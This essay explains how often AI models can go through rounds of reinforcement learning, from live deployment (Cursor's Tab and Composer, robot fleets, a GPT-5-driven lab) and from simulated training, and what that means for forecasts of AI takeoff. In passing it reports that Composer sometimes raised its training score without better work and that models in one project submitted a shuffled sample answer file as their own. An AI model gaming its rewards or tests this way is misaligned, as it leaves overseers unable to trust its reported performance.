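# Learning from deployment and learning in simulation: how many rounds of improvement fit in a year?

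## What counts as one iteration of learning?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies first train language models to predict text, then use RL to turn them into systems that solve mathematics problems, write software or operate a computer. The model can act on practice tasks in a simulated environment, or it can do real work for users. A simulated task can restart as soon as the score arrives, but it may take hours, months or years to find out whether real work succeeded.

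Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last, partly because they disagree about how many rounds of learning fit into a year. Their estimates of that number differ partly because researchers use the word "iteration" for events of very different size.

### Episodes, updates and checkpoints

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning (RL) on Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the scoring with a simplified case in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so training for a higher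 score pushes Tab to show nothing when p is below 25%, without anyone having to program that rule. The algorithm lets the model behave somewhat randomly, then adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make the behaviour that scored well more likely.

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from start to score. An episode is a single suggestion for Tab, but may include hundreds of actions for an agent that repairs software. Horizon length is how long a task runs before anyone can judge its outcome. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the result that scores it.

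A weight update is one adjustment of the model, usually after a batch of episodes. *DORA* (2026), a paper on software for large-scale RL, divides each training step into generating attempts, computing their rewards and training on them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Developers can test it, train it further or release it.

A model's policy is its current way of acting. Data are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model and off-policy if they come from an older or different one. The mathematics behind Tab's training assumes on-policy data, but every update makes the existing data slightly off-policy. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect on-policy data for the next step.

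### Simulated practice and learning from deployment

Simulated RL takes place in environments that developers build for training, where software can reset, repeat and score the tasks. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. One measure of the amount of practice in a training set is task-time, which is how long the tasks would take a human.

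Deployment learning changes a model's weights based on what happened when it worked for real users. Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, both this way and in simulation, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues compare the two methods in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Simulation works well for coding because a computer is easy to imitate. The person giving the computer instructions is much harder to imitate, and a model that practises on simulated users can learn the simulation's errors. This is a problem of transfer, which is how much learning in one setting improves a model's performance in another.

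Learning from real users avoids that mismatch, but the developer has to wait for users to act and then score what they do. The score is often a proxy, a quickly available measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, a programmer who accepts a suggestion today does not yet know whether the code will cause trouble next year.

Many deployed systems do not learn from use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual pattern "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy offline, freeze it, deploy it, and retrain it when its performance has slipped. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played with frozen weights. A company can follow this pattern and still release new versions often, by taking intermediate checkpoints from a long simulated training run, adding some finishing work and shipping them. Interconnects' *What comes next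 with reinforcement learning* distinguishes this practice from true continual learning. Users see the model keep improving, though it may have learned nothing from them.

### Four events with one name

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail about one training run to show how far apart the possible iteration counts are. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero by simulated RL on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Each weight update used 512 episodes, made up of 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The run took 10,400 updates and about 198 hours. The episode count and average intervals below are calculated from these figures.

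| Unit | Number in the run | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | about 5.3 million | 0.13 seconds, with many running in parallel |
| Weight update | 10,400 | 69 seconds |
| Released checkpoint | 1 | 198 hours |
| New model generation | 0 | none |

A new model generation is a successor for which the developer repeats large parts of the training, as when GPT-4 followed GPT-3. The R1-Zero run started from a base model that DeepSeek already had, so it counts as zero new generations.

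At R1-Zero's pace, a developer would make about 460,000 weight updates in a year. Jackson and colleagues note in their account of Tab that most providers of language models release a named model every few months, or perhaps four a year. Two forecasters describing the same company could therefore report hundreds of thousands of iterations a year or only four, depending on whether they count weight updates or releases.

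Research papers use "iteration" just as loosely. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), one iteration means deploying an agent to people, collecting their feedback, updating the model that predicts their ratings, training a new agent and evaluating it. The researchers ran two iterations and collected 55,000 episodes for the first. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) counts a whole model generation as one iteration.

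The update cycle is the most useful unit for comparing simulation with deployment. It is one full round of acting, receiving results, changing the model and putting the changed model to work. In simulation, the changed model goes to work on the next batch of practice. R1-Zero produced attempts in batches of 8,192 and was updated 16 times on each batch, so its 10,400 updates amount to about 650 update cycles of 18 minutes each.

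### How many cycles fit in a year

A year has 8,760 hours. If each cycle starts only when the previous one has finished, then:

cycles per year = 8,760 ÷ (feedback delay + time to train, test and release)

with both times in hours.

| Total cycle time | Hours | Cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 | 1,752 |
| 1 day | 24 | 365 |
| 90 days | 2,160 | about 4 |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 1 |

Five hours is roughly how often Cursor can replace Composer. R1-Zero's 18-minute rounds would come to nearly 29,000 a year.

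How much a developer gains from faster engineering depends on whether feedback or the rest of the cycle takes longer. Suppose feedback takes one hour and everything else takes four. Halving the four hours, through faster chips and quicker testing, raises the count from 1,752 to 2,920 iterations a year. If feedback takes 90 days instead, the same improvement leaves the count at about 4.05.

### Why the count is not a speed

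The speed of improvement depends on both the number of cycles and the gain per cycle. If every cycle improves performance by the same proportion g, then N cycles multiply it by (1 + g)^N. Daily cycles at 0.1% each multiply performance by 1.001^365, or about 1.44, over a year, while four quarterly cycles at 15% each multiply it by 1.15^4, or about 1.75. A year of five-hour cycles, 1,752 in all, at 0.01% each gives about 1.19, less than the 1.25 from a single annual cycle that adds 25%. In both comparisons, the route with fewer cycles improves performance more because its gain per cycle is large enough to make up the difference. For small gains, N × g is a good guide to which route improves performance more.

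N and g also have to describe the same event. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This can be counted as one release with a gain of about 400%, or as 10,400 updates with an average compound gain of 0.015%. Combining the number of updates with the gain per release would predict progress that is far too fast.

The gain depends partly on sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from a given number of episodes. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), instead defined it as how much a model learns from each update. The two quantities differ when one update draws on 512 episodes.

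The bigger problem with the compounding formula is that g usually shrinks. Corrêa and colleagues simulated repeated deployment with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, and a program kept only the correct solutions, much as users might share only the answers that worked. The researchers then trained the next generation on those solutions. From the original model to the fifth generation, the average number of puzzles solved was 52, 110, 132, 149, 142 and 154. The first cycle more than doubled the score, and the next four together added 41%. If g had stayed at its first value, the formula would give about 2,160 solved puzzles for the fifth generation, more than the 1,000 in the test.

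In the same experiment, one cycle with the filter led to a higher score than five cycles without it. When the researchers trained on all the attempts, right and wrong, five cycles brought the score only to 79. They used a small model in a mock deployment and tested it on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

Larger training runs flatten out too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on simulated RL, with the longest runs lasting over 7,000 steps. They found that the pass rate R on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve in the computation C:

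R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is 1, the first three doublings of computation beyond C_mid add 17%, 13% and 9% of the possible gain.

Some of that flattening occurs because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The curve also describes a fixed model trained on fixed data, and its ceiling changes when developers change the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A new model generation might also start a new curve, so four generations could bring more improvement than thousands of further updates to an old model.

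### Overlapping cycles

Learning can continue while results are pending, although the formula for cycles per year assumes that it stops. Suppose a company starts a new batch of 90-day projects every day. It learns nothing for the first 90 days, but after that a batch of results arrives daily, and the company can update its model 365 times a year.

Each of those updates, however, responds to decisions the model made 90 days and up to 90 versions earlier. If an update introduces a mistake, the first full results from the changed model arrive 90 days later. The company can still try something, see the result, and adjust only about four times a year. Overlapping the cycles makes updates more frequent but doesn't shorten the feedback delay.

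Simulated training already works this way on a small scale. In synchronous training, the whole system waits for the slowest attempt in a batch. Asynchronous training lets new attempts begin while the model is still updating on old ones, and *DORA* describes the usual safeguard, a limit on how many model versions old an attempt may be. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), data becomes outdated both while a long attempt is still running and while the finished attempt waits to be used for training. Khatri and colleagues let training run up to eight steps ahead of the model that was generating attempts, and found that this limit worked best of those they tried.

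Training on old data limits how large each update can safely be. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for a common RL algorithm in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and S, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the attempts. Above a certain learning rate, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The highest safe rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/S, so doubling the number of updates between refreshes meant halving the size of each. The extra updates therefore produced little or no extra change in the model. The main experiments used models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and none of the corrections that other researchers have devised for stale data, so larger systems may tolerate more. But a lag of eight steps is far shorter than one of 90 daily versions,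 and these results give little reason to assume that the same methods would work at the longer lag.

In his June 2025 essay, Patel applied the problem of delay to AI agents that operate a computer. Such an agent must do two hours of work "before we can even see if it did it right". If training and release take no time, two-hour tasks allow 4,380 cycles a year, while two-month projects allow only six. As AI systems take on longer work, can simulated practice, parallel copies and quick proxies supply enough learning to make up for having fewer cycles, or will the pace of improvement depend on how long real-world results take?

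## How often do deployed systems update from live use?

Two-month projects would allow only six cycles a year, but the systems that companies now train on live use do much shorter tasks. A programmer judges a code suggestion in a moment, a robot finishes a task in minutes, and a coding agent usually gets feedback from its user within an hour. Developers have published how quickly they update these models from results, but much less about how much each cycle improves them.

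### Code suggestions

Cursor's Tab model runs on every user action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or ignore a suggestion as they type, so feedback is almost immediate. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. That allows 12 to 16 cycles a day, or 4,380 to 5,840 a year. If requests arrive at an even rate, each cycle brings in 25 to 33 million of them, though Cursor may not train on them all.

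Tab needs on-policy data because of the way Cursor calculates each update. The method, called policy gradient, estimates which way to move the weights θ:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, R is the score, and E is an average over many suggestions. The average gives the right direction only if the current model made the suggestions.

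The Tab model that Cursor trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 in the same situations, still accept about 30, and reject 49 instead of 70. Live training mostly taught Tab when to show nothing, which spares programmers a lot of distraction but is a different kind of progress from writing better code.

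Some of this effect is possible without retraining the main model. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the programmer Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score each situation and showed no suggestion when the score fell below 15%. Cursor chose to build that judgement into Tab itself. Its account omits how many updates went into the new model, so readers can't calculate the gain per cycle from it.

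### Robot fleets

A robot has to finish its task before anyone can score it, so feedback takes minutes rather than seconds. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to control 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four involved restocking groceries. The other four, which were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, typically took three to five minutes per attempt.

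The training had three stages, and only the last used live experience:

| Stage | Data | Score, all eight tasks | Score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | 337 hours | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| RL on stored data | 653 hours, including the demonstrations | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| RL during operation | about 60 more robot-hours, collected in 4 hours | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Live learning therefore contributed 0.07 of the total gain of 0.19. The average understates its effect, because the robots already scored 0.97 on groceries before the last stage and had little room to improve. On the long tasks, the live stage closed more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The average also combines success rates for groceries with step-by-step scores for the long tasks. Evaluators gave half marks for a step that needed a second try, so an average of 0.95 does not mean that the robots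 completed 95% of tasks.

During the live stage, robots uploaded each attempt when it ended. A central system trained on roughly equal amounts of stored and new data and sent out an updated model every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run, an attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the training system, and a new model took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Adding these delays to a three-to-five-minute attempt gives a loop of at least four to six minutes, not counting training. At most about 55 such loops could run back to back in four hours. The true number depends on how long 50 training steps take, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

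The researchers also tested RECAP, an earlier method, in two rounds. The robots collected about 60 hours of attempts, the researchers retrained the model, and the robots collected another 60 hours. RECAP reached 0.85. Continuous updating reached 0.95 with half as much new robot time, but it started from the model that had scored 0.88, while RECAP started from the one that had scored 0.76. The two methods also learn from the data differently, so this comparison can't show how much the frequent updates helped.

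*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides a more direct test. Sixteen robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes, and the researchers varied how often the robots received new weights. Before this practice, the model succeeded in 79.2% of trials.

| Training steps between updates | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
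| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

The middle setting did best, and the most frequent updates brought no improvement over the starting model. The researchers suggest that very short intervals between updates may leave too little experience from each version. With 120 trials per setting, chance could explain the difference between 80.0% and 86.7%, but is less likely to explain the one between 75.0% and 86.7%. The result covers only one task and one training method, but direct evidence on update frequency is rare.

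How the system used its data mattered more than how often it updated. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When an attempt failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the model on those moments more often. Without that search, the success rate fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 86.7% to 64.2%. The worst choice of update interval lowered it by 11.7 points.

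The researchers then ran 96 robots for one working day. The robots made 9,834 attempts, and their success rate on phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People steering the robots remotely succeeded at the same task 75.0% of the time. The robots worked independently, which kept the supply of data high. The median attempt took 3.2 minutes, but some robots were much slower than others or had to pause for resets and repairs. The researchers replayed the day's records as if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot still at work. In this replay, a typical round took 9.3 minutes, and the fleet completed only a third as many attempts.

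These robots handled real objects, but they repeated chosen tasks under staff supervision. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the robot maker's summary of the 16-robot study, describes large-scale learning in homes, stores and factories as a future step. Robots in customers' homes would have nobody to reset the scene or mark each attempt, so useful feedback might arrive more slowly than in either study.

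### A coding agent

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does have real users. Most of its tasks are still short enough that users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' work with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software turns the users' responses into scores.
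3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

Training Composer takes this much data because its scores are noisy. One user's annoyed reply may have little to do with the quality of the code, and patterns show up only across a large batch. Collecting less data would shorten the cycle but make each update less reliable. The five-hour cycle also keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version of the model being updated.

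Cursor says it can release an improved Composer "as often as every five hours". That would be at most 1,752 updates a year, and only if Cursor ran the loop day and night and every checkpoint passed its tests.

To measure the gain, Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives one group of users the changed model and another group the existing one, on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
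| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time for a response | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small, and the third is in speed rather than the quality of the code. All three can be measured quickly, and Composer sometimes learned to raise its training score without doing better work. Cursor doesn't report the margin of error, the number of users or the length of the test, so it's hard to tell how precise the figures are.

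It also leaves out the number of cycles behind these gains. The 2.28% rise in edits kept averages about 0.45% per cycle if it came from one day's five updates, but about 0.016% if it came from the 144 cycles in a month of continuous updating. The published result rules out neither figure, so a forecast that multiplied 1,752 cycles by a gain per cycle could use either, though they differ nearly thirtyfold.

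Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. Users may check on a background agent only every few hours, or less often. Their feedback should be clearer, because they will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. If feedback took eight hours instead of one, and the other four hours of the cycle stayed the same, the cycle would grow from five hours to 12 and the maximum would fall from 1,752 cycles a year to 730. Each cycle would then have to improve the model 2.4 times as much to keep the same pace. Clearer feedback might achieve that, but Cursor has not yet reported results from such a loop and says it is working to adapt its training.

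Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A specialised model could learn from the users it is built for, but it would have fewer users than the general model. If it needed batches as large as the general model's, each would take longer to collect.

### A laboratory

In biology, a loop can slow down even when a machine designs the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other ingredients instead of inside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, and an automated laboratory mixed and incubated them and measured how much protein they produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results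 and designed the next batch.

The project completed six rounds in six months, a pace of 12 a year. A recipe needs only about 20 hours of incubation, so 438 rounds would fit in a year if incubation were the only limit. The laboratory tested between 1,656 and 7,809 recipes in each round. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in total, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580.

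The best recipe produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best previously published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Dividing that 40% by six would not give the improvement per round, because the comparison is with another team's recipe, not GPT-5's first attempt, and the project's staff changed much more than the recipes along the way. They added ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed, then switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. In the fourth round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the earlier record. Costs and yields improved sharply in that round, but so much had changed at once that there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from earlier results.

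OpenAI reports that GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds and two months of getting the tools and the paper. Even at that faster pace, a round lasted about 20 days, and incubation took only 4% of that time. Staff had to prepare and load the materials, obtain new ingredients and fix problems with the procedure. In the first round, for example, repeated measurements of the same recipe sometimes varied by more than 40%. Staff reformulated several of the stock solutions, which reduced the variation on a typical plate to 17%. Before that, errors in dispensing liquids probably caused some of the apparent differences between recipes.

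In the laboratory case, unlike with Tab, Composer and the robots, the recipes could improve between rounds without any change to the model's weights, because GPT-5 received the results as a data file. Training a model on such results would add the time for training and release to each round. OpenAI notes that the project covered one protein and one production system, so the same recipes may not work as well elsewhere.

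### Where the time goes

In most of these cases, waiting for results takes up only a small part of the cycle. The table uses assumed response times of seconds for Tab users and a full hour for Composer users. For the robots, it covers the long tasks but excludes training time.

| System | Feedback delay | Full cycle | Feedback as a share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | seconds | 1.5–2 hours | under 1% |
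| 16-robot fleet | 3–5 minutes | at least 4–6 minutes | up to about 80% |
| Composer | up to 1 hour | about 5 hours | up to 20% |
| Protein laboratory | about 20 hours | about 30 days | 3% |

Faster engineering could therefore still make three of the four loops much faster. The laboratory could run ten times as many rounds and still spend most of its time on things other than incubation. The robots have less room to speed up, unless training takes much longer than the attempts themselves. People can judge the work of all four systems within about a day, so these systems don't show how a loop would perform when results take months.

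### Named releases

Most other providers release a named model every few months and train on fixed datasets or pay people to judge the model's answers, according to Jackson and colleagues. If releases come 90 days apart, Tab could go through at least 1,080 cycles between releases and Composer up to 432, while the protein laboratory would complete about three rounds.

The time between releases is a poor measure of how often a company learns from its users. Cursor announced Composer in October 2025 and was reporting live improvements to version 1.5 by March 2026. Its version numbers change only every few months, but it can replace the model's weights several times a day. Another company might save months of user conversations and train its next model on them, which would also be learning from deployment, but with a cycle as long as the time between releases.

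According to Cursor, routine weight updates from live use were unusual in the industry in September 2025. This is one company's description of most, but not all, of its competitors. It is also more than a year old, and some of the largest AI laboratories may have adopted the practice since. Tab and Composer show that a company with enough users can update weights several times a day, at least for work that those users judge quickly.

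## How much practice does simulated training supply?

Simulated training doesn't have to wait for users, so how much practice it supplies depends on how many tasks a developer has and how quickly a model can attempt them. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025), from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, estimates that RL on the scale of the largest pre-training (text-prediction) runs would use tasks totalling about 10,000 years of task-time.

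### The 10,000-year estimate

The calculation scales up one known training run, DeepSeek-R1's. It measures computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task-time in R1's training | 600,000 problems × 5 minutes | 5.7 years |
| Increase in computation | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times |
| Task-time in the larger run | 5.7 years × 1,000 | 5,700 years |

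Barnett and colleagues round the first result to six years, which gives 6,000 in the last line, and settle on 10,000 as the likely order of magnitude. They add that a precise figure is difficult to give because future runs may reuse tasks more or less than R1 did.

These years count every hour, including nights and weekends, so 10,000 of them equal 43,800 working years of 2,000 hours each. Barnett and colleagues compare their total to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, which they put at around 10,000 years each. If those are ordinary working years, the training set would contain more than four such projects' worth of work.

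The estimate counts each task once, however often the model attempts it. A model would get about 146,000 years of practice from 5,700 years of tasks if, like R1-Zero, it made 16 attempts per question and 1.6 passes through the data. Barnett and colleagues started from a budget, so their figure is the number of tasks a company could afford to train on. A model might need fewer or more to reach a given level of skill.

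### Checking R1's figures

The 600,000 problems appear to come from a different part of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct worked solutions for the model to imitate, sometimes keeping several for the same question. It lists only 80,000 reasoning questions for RL, made up of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. R1-Zero's step count implies a different total of 208,000 questions, if its 10,400 updates of 32 questions each (332,800 uses) amount to 1.6 passes.

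At five minutes each, 80,000 questions come to 0.76 years and 208,000 to about two years. A thousandfold increase would give 760 or 2,000 years instead of 5,700.

The computation figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is probably wrong too, and correcting it pushes the answer back up. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. To perform that many operations in that time, each chip would have needed to average 1.2 × 10¹⁵ a second, more than its rated maximum of about 10¹⁵ for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in real training runs average well below their maximum. At 30% of the maximum, the two runs would have used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and reaching 6 × 10²⁶ would take a 3,900-fold increase. With that multiplier, the two question counts give about 3,000 and 7,700 years. The estimate of 10,000 years is therefore still reasonable as an order of magnitude, but partly because two errors offset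 each other.

### Minutes, attempts and passes

The rest of the calculation assumes that future training resembles R1's. In general:

task-time = C ÷ (k × attempts per task × passes)

C is the total computation, and k is the computation for one attempt at a year's worth of tasks. Starting from Mechanize's 5,700 years, changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | Task-time |
|---|---|
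| 1 minute per problem instead of 5 | 1,100 years |
| 30 minutes per problem | 34,000 years |
| 64 attempts per task instead of 16 | 1,400 years |
| 1 attempt per task | 91,000 years |
| 5 passes instead of 1.6 | 1,800 years |
| 10 times the computation per attempt | 570 years |

The five-minute average is a guess. The AIME competition allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, while a multiple-choice science question might take a minute or two. Newer training sets contain much longer tasks. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a training run on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law, each set in a simulated company with its own documents, email and chat.

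The number of attempts matters because DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the correct ones receive +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 get the same score, the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them.

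Most published runs have used about as many attempts per task as R1's 16. Mercor also used 16, while the software agents in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made 10. But *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that needs only one. If that method became standard and developers didn't compensate by making more passes over their tasks, they would need 16 times as many tasks to use the same budget.

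Developers differ more on repetition. The recipe in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 synthetic tasks, eight attempts at each and five passes. At the extreme, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a plan for 1,000 to 2,000 training steps on a single example. A large number of steps therefore doesn't imply a large supply of tasks.

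Linear scaling also assumes that k stays constant. A larger model needs more computation per token, so it gets through fewer tasks on the same budget. The amount of practice needed for a given result can also change with the quality of the scoring. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to answer research questions and scored its answers against detailed checklists built from evidence. After 140 steps, the model matched the average score that an earlier system, DR Tulu, had reached after 1,900, with 6.8 times fewer attempts. Training cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000. The comparison is between whole training recipes, so better scoring may not account for all of the saving.

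### Running faster than real time

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems in 198 hours. If each attempt would take a person five minutes, that equals 51 years of round-the-clock human practice, or about six years for each day of training.

Game-playing systems had already gone faster. In 2018, OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five, its system for playing the team video game Dota 2, played about 180 years of games against itself every day. At that rate, 10,000 years would take 56 days. Most of this speed came from running many games at once, but each game can also run faster than real time. The program calculates each moment from the previous one and the players' moves. When a human is playing, it then waits so that the picture moves at a natural speed. In training, it can skip both drawing the picture and waiting.

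This shortcut helps less in office work and programming. If software tests need ten minutes of computing, the model has to wait ten minutes for the result. A language model also writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a model may have to produce thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a score. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take 2.8 hours.

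### What slows a simulated cycle

Generating attempts usually takes more time than learning from them. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks in which generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as training. Eliminating the remaining 18.2% would make the run only 1.22 times as fast.

Slow tools can discourage developers from training on a type of work. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. From the company's earlier V3 model to R1, scores rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to the limited software training.

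*Frontis-MA1* (2026) shows how long a training step takes when the tools are slow. The researchers trained a model to build machine-learning systems, so each attempt produced a program that had to train a smaller model before it could be scored. A step covered 256 attempts, 16 at each of 16 tasks, and included two weight updates. Steps averaged 97.0 minutes with synchronous training, which waits for every attempt, and 50.8 minutes with asynchronous training. Asynchronous training would allow about 10,300 steps a year. R1-Zero's rounds took 18 minutes and covered 32 times as many attempts, though on different hardware.

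The difference between 97.0 and 50.8 minutes came from stragglers, the few attempts that take much longer than the rest. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the longest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. If the median is 30 minutes, a synchronous round takes over two hours, and most of the machines are idle for much of that time.

Asynchronous training recovers some of the lost time. *Part II* (2025), a paper on training software called ROLL Flash, reports a test in which response times varied widely. Letting the model work on other attempts while one waited for its environment cut the average step from 892 to 362 seconds. On real software tasks, the same change cut training time by a smaller share, from 10.22 to 8.32 hours.

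This approach also has limits. Mercor could tolerate up to 1,024 unfinished attempts before their data became too old, but its GPUs had enough memory for only 550 with a 35-billion-parameter model and 300 with a 397-billion-parameter one. Easy tasks also tend to finish first, which can skew the early data. Mercor attributes an initial dip in its scores to this. In two *Frontis-MA1* runs, by contrast, the number of times each task came up stayed within two of the median.

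### A two-hour episode

If a simulated task takes two hours to run and the model must learn from each result before its next attempt, it can complete at most 12 rounds a day, or 4,380 a year. The limit is the same for two-hour tasks in the real world. Running 1,000 copies in parallel raises the number of episodes to 12,000 a day but leaves the number of rounds at 12. If training adds half an hour to each round, the maximum falls to 9.6 rounds a day.

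At 12 rounds a day, R1-Zero's 650 update cycles would have taken 54 days instead of eight. If the developers had collected fresh attempts for each of its 10,400 weight updates, the run would have taken almost two and a half years.

Such episodes are close to current practice. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, note that computer-use tasks often last several hours and that longer tasks slow down every RL iteration. Some developers cut attempts short. The software-repair run in *Li²SAO* (2026) lasted 200 steps and capped each attempt at one hour and 300 turns. Its system could also replace the model's weights between two actions of an unfinished attempt, so a newer version might finish an attempt that an older one had started. This keeps the data fresher, but each attempt is still scored only when it ends.

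The two hours here are elapsed time. A task that takes a person two hours may take a model ten minutes, which would allow 144 rounds a day. Much of a simulated episode can get shorter as chips and software improve, unlike the wait for a real customer's decision, but how much shorter depends on the tools. If the model spends one hour writing and one hour waiting for programs to run, making it write ten times faster shortens the episode to 66 minutes and raises the maximum from 12 rounds a day to about 22.

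### What environments cost

Someone also has to build the tasks. Each needs starting files, working tools and a reliable way to score the result, and faults are easy to miss. Mercor found that one of its presentation tools returned nothing even when it had worked. Fixing this and similar faults raised the untrained 35-billion-parameter model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as one pass of training on the faulty version would have added. During the *Frontis-MA1* project, some models learned to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it as their own work. The researchers then had another AI model check each program for cheating before running it.

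Mechanize argues that developers should pay far more for good tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compare the price of a task with the computation that a developer will spend on it:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

Over five runs, the computation costs $2,400 per task. Saving money on the task itself would make little sense, because a poor task wastes all that computation. In August 2025, Mechanize expected AI companies to be spending a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Mechanize sells environments, so it would gain if they did.

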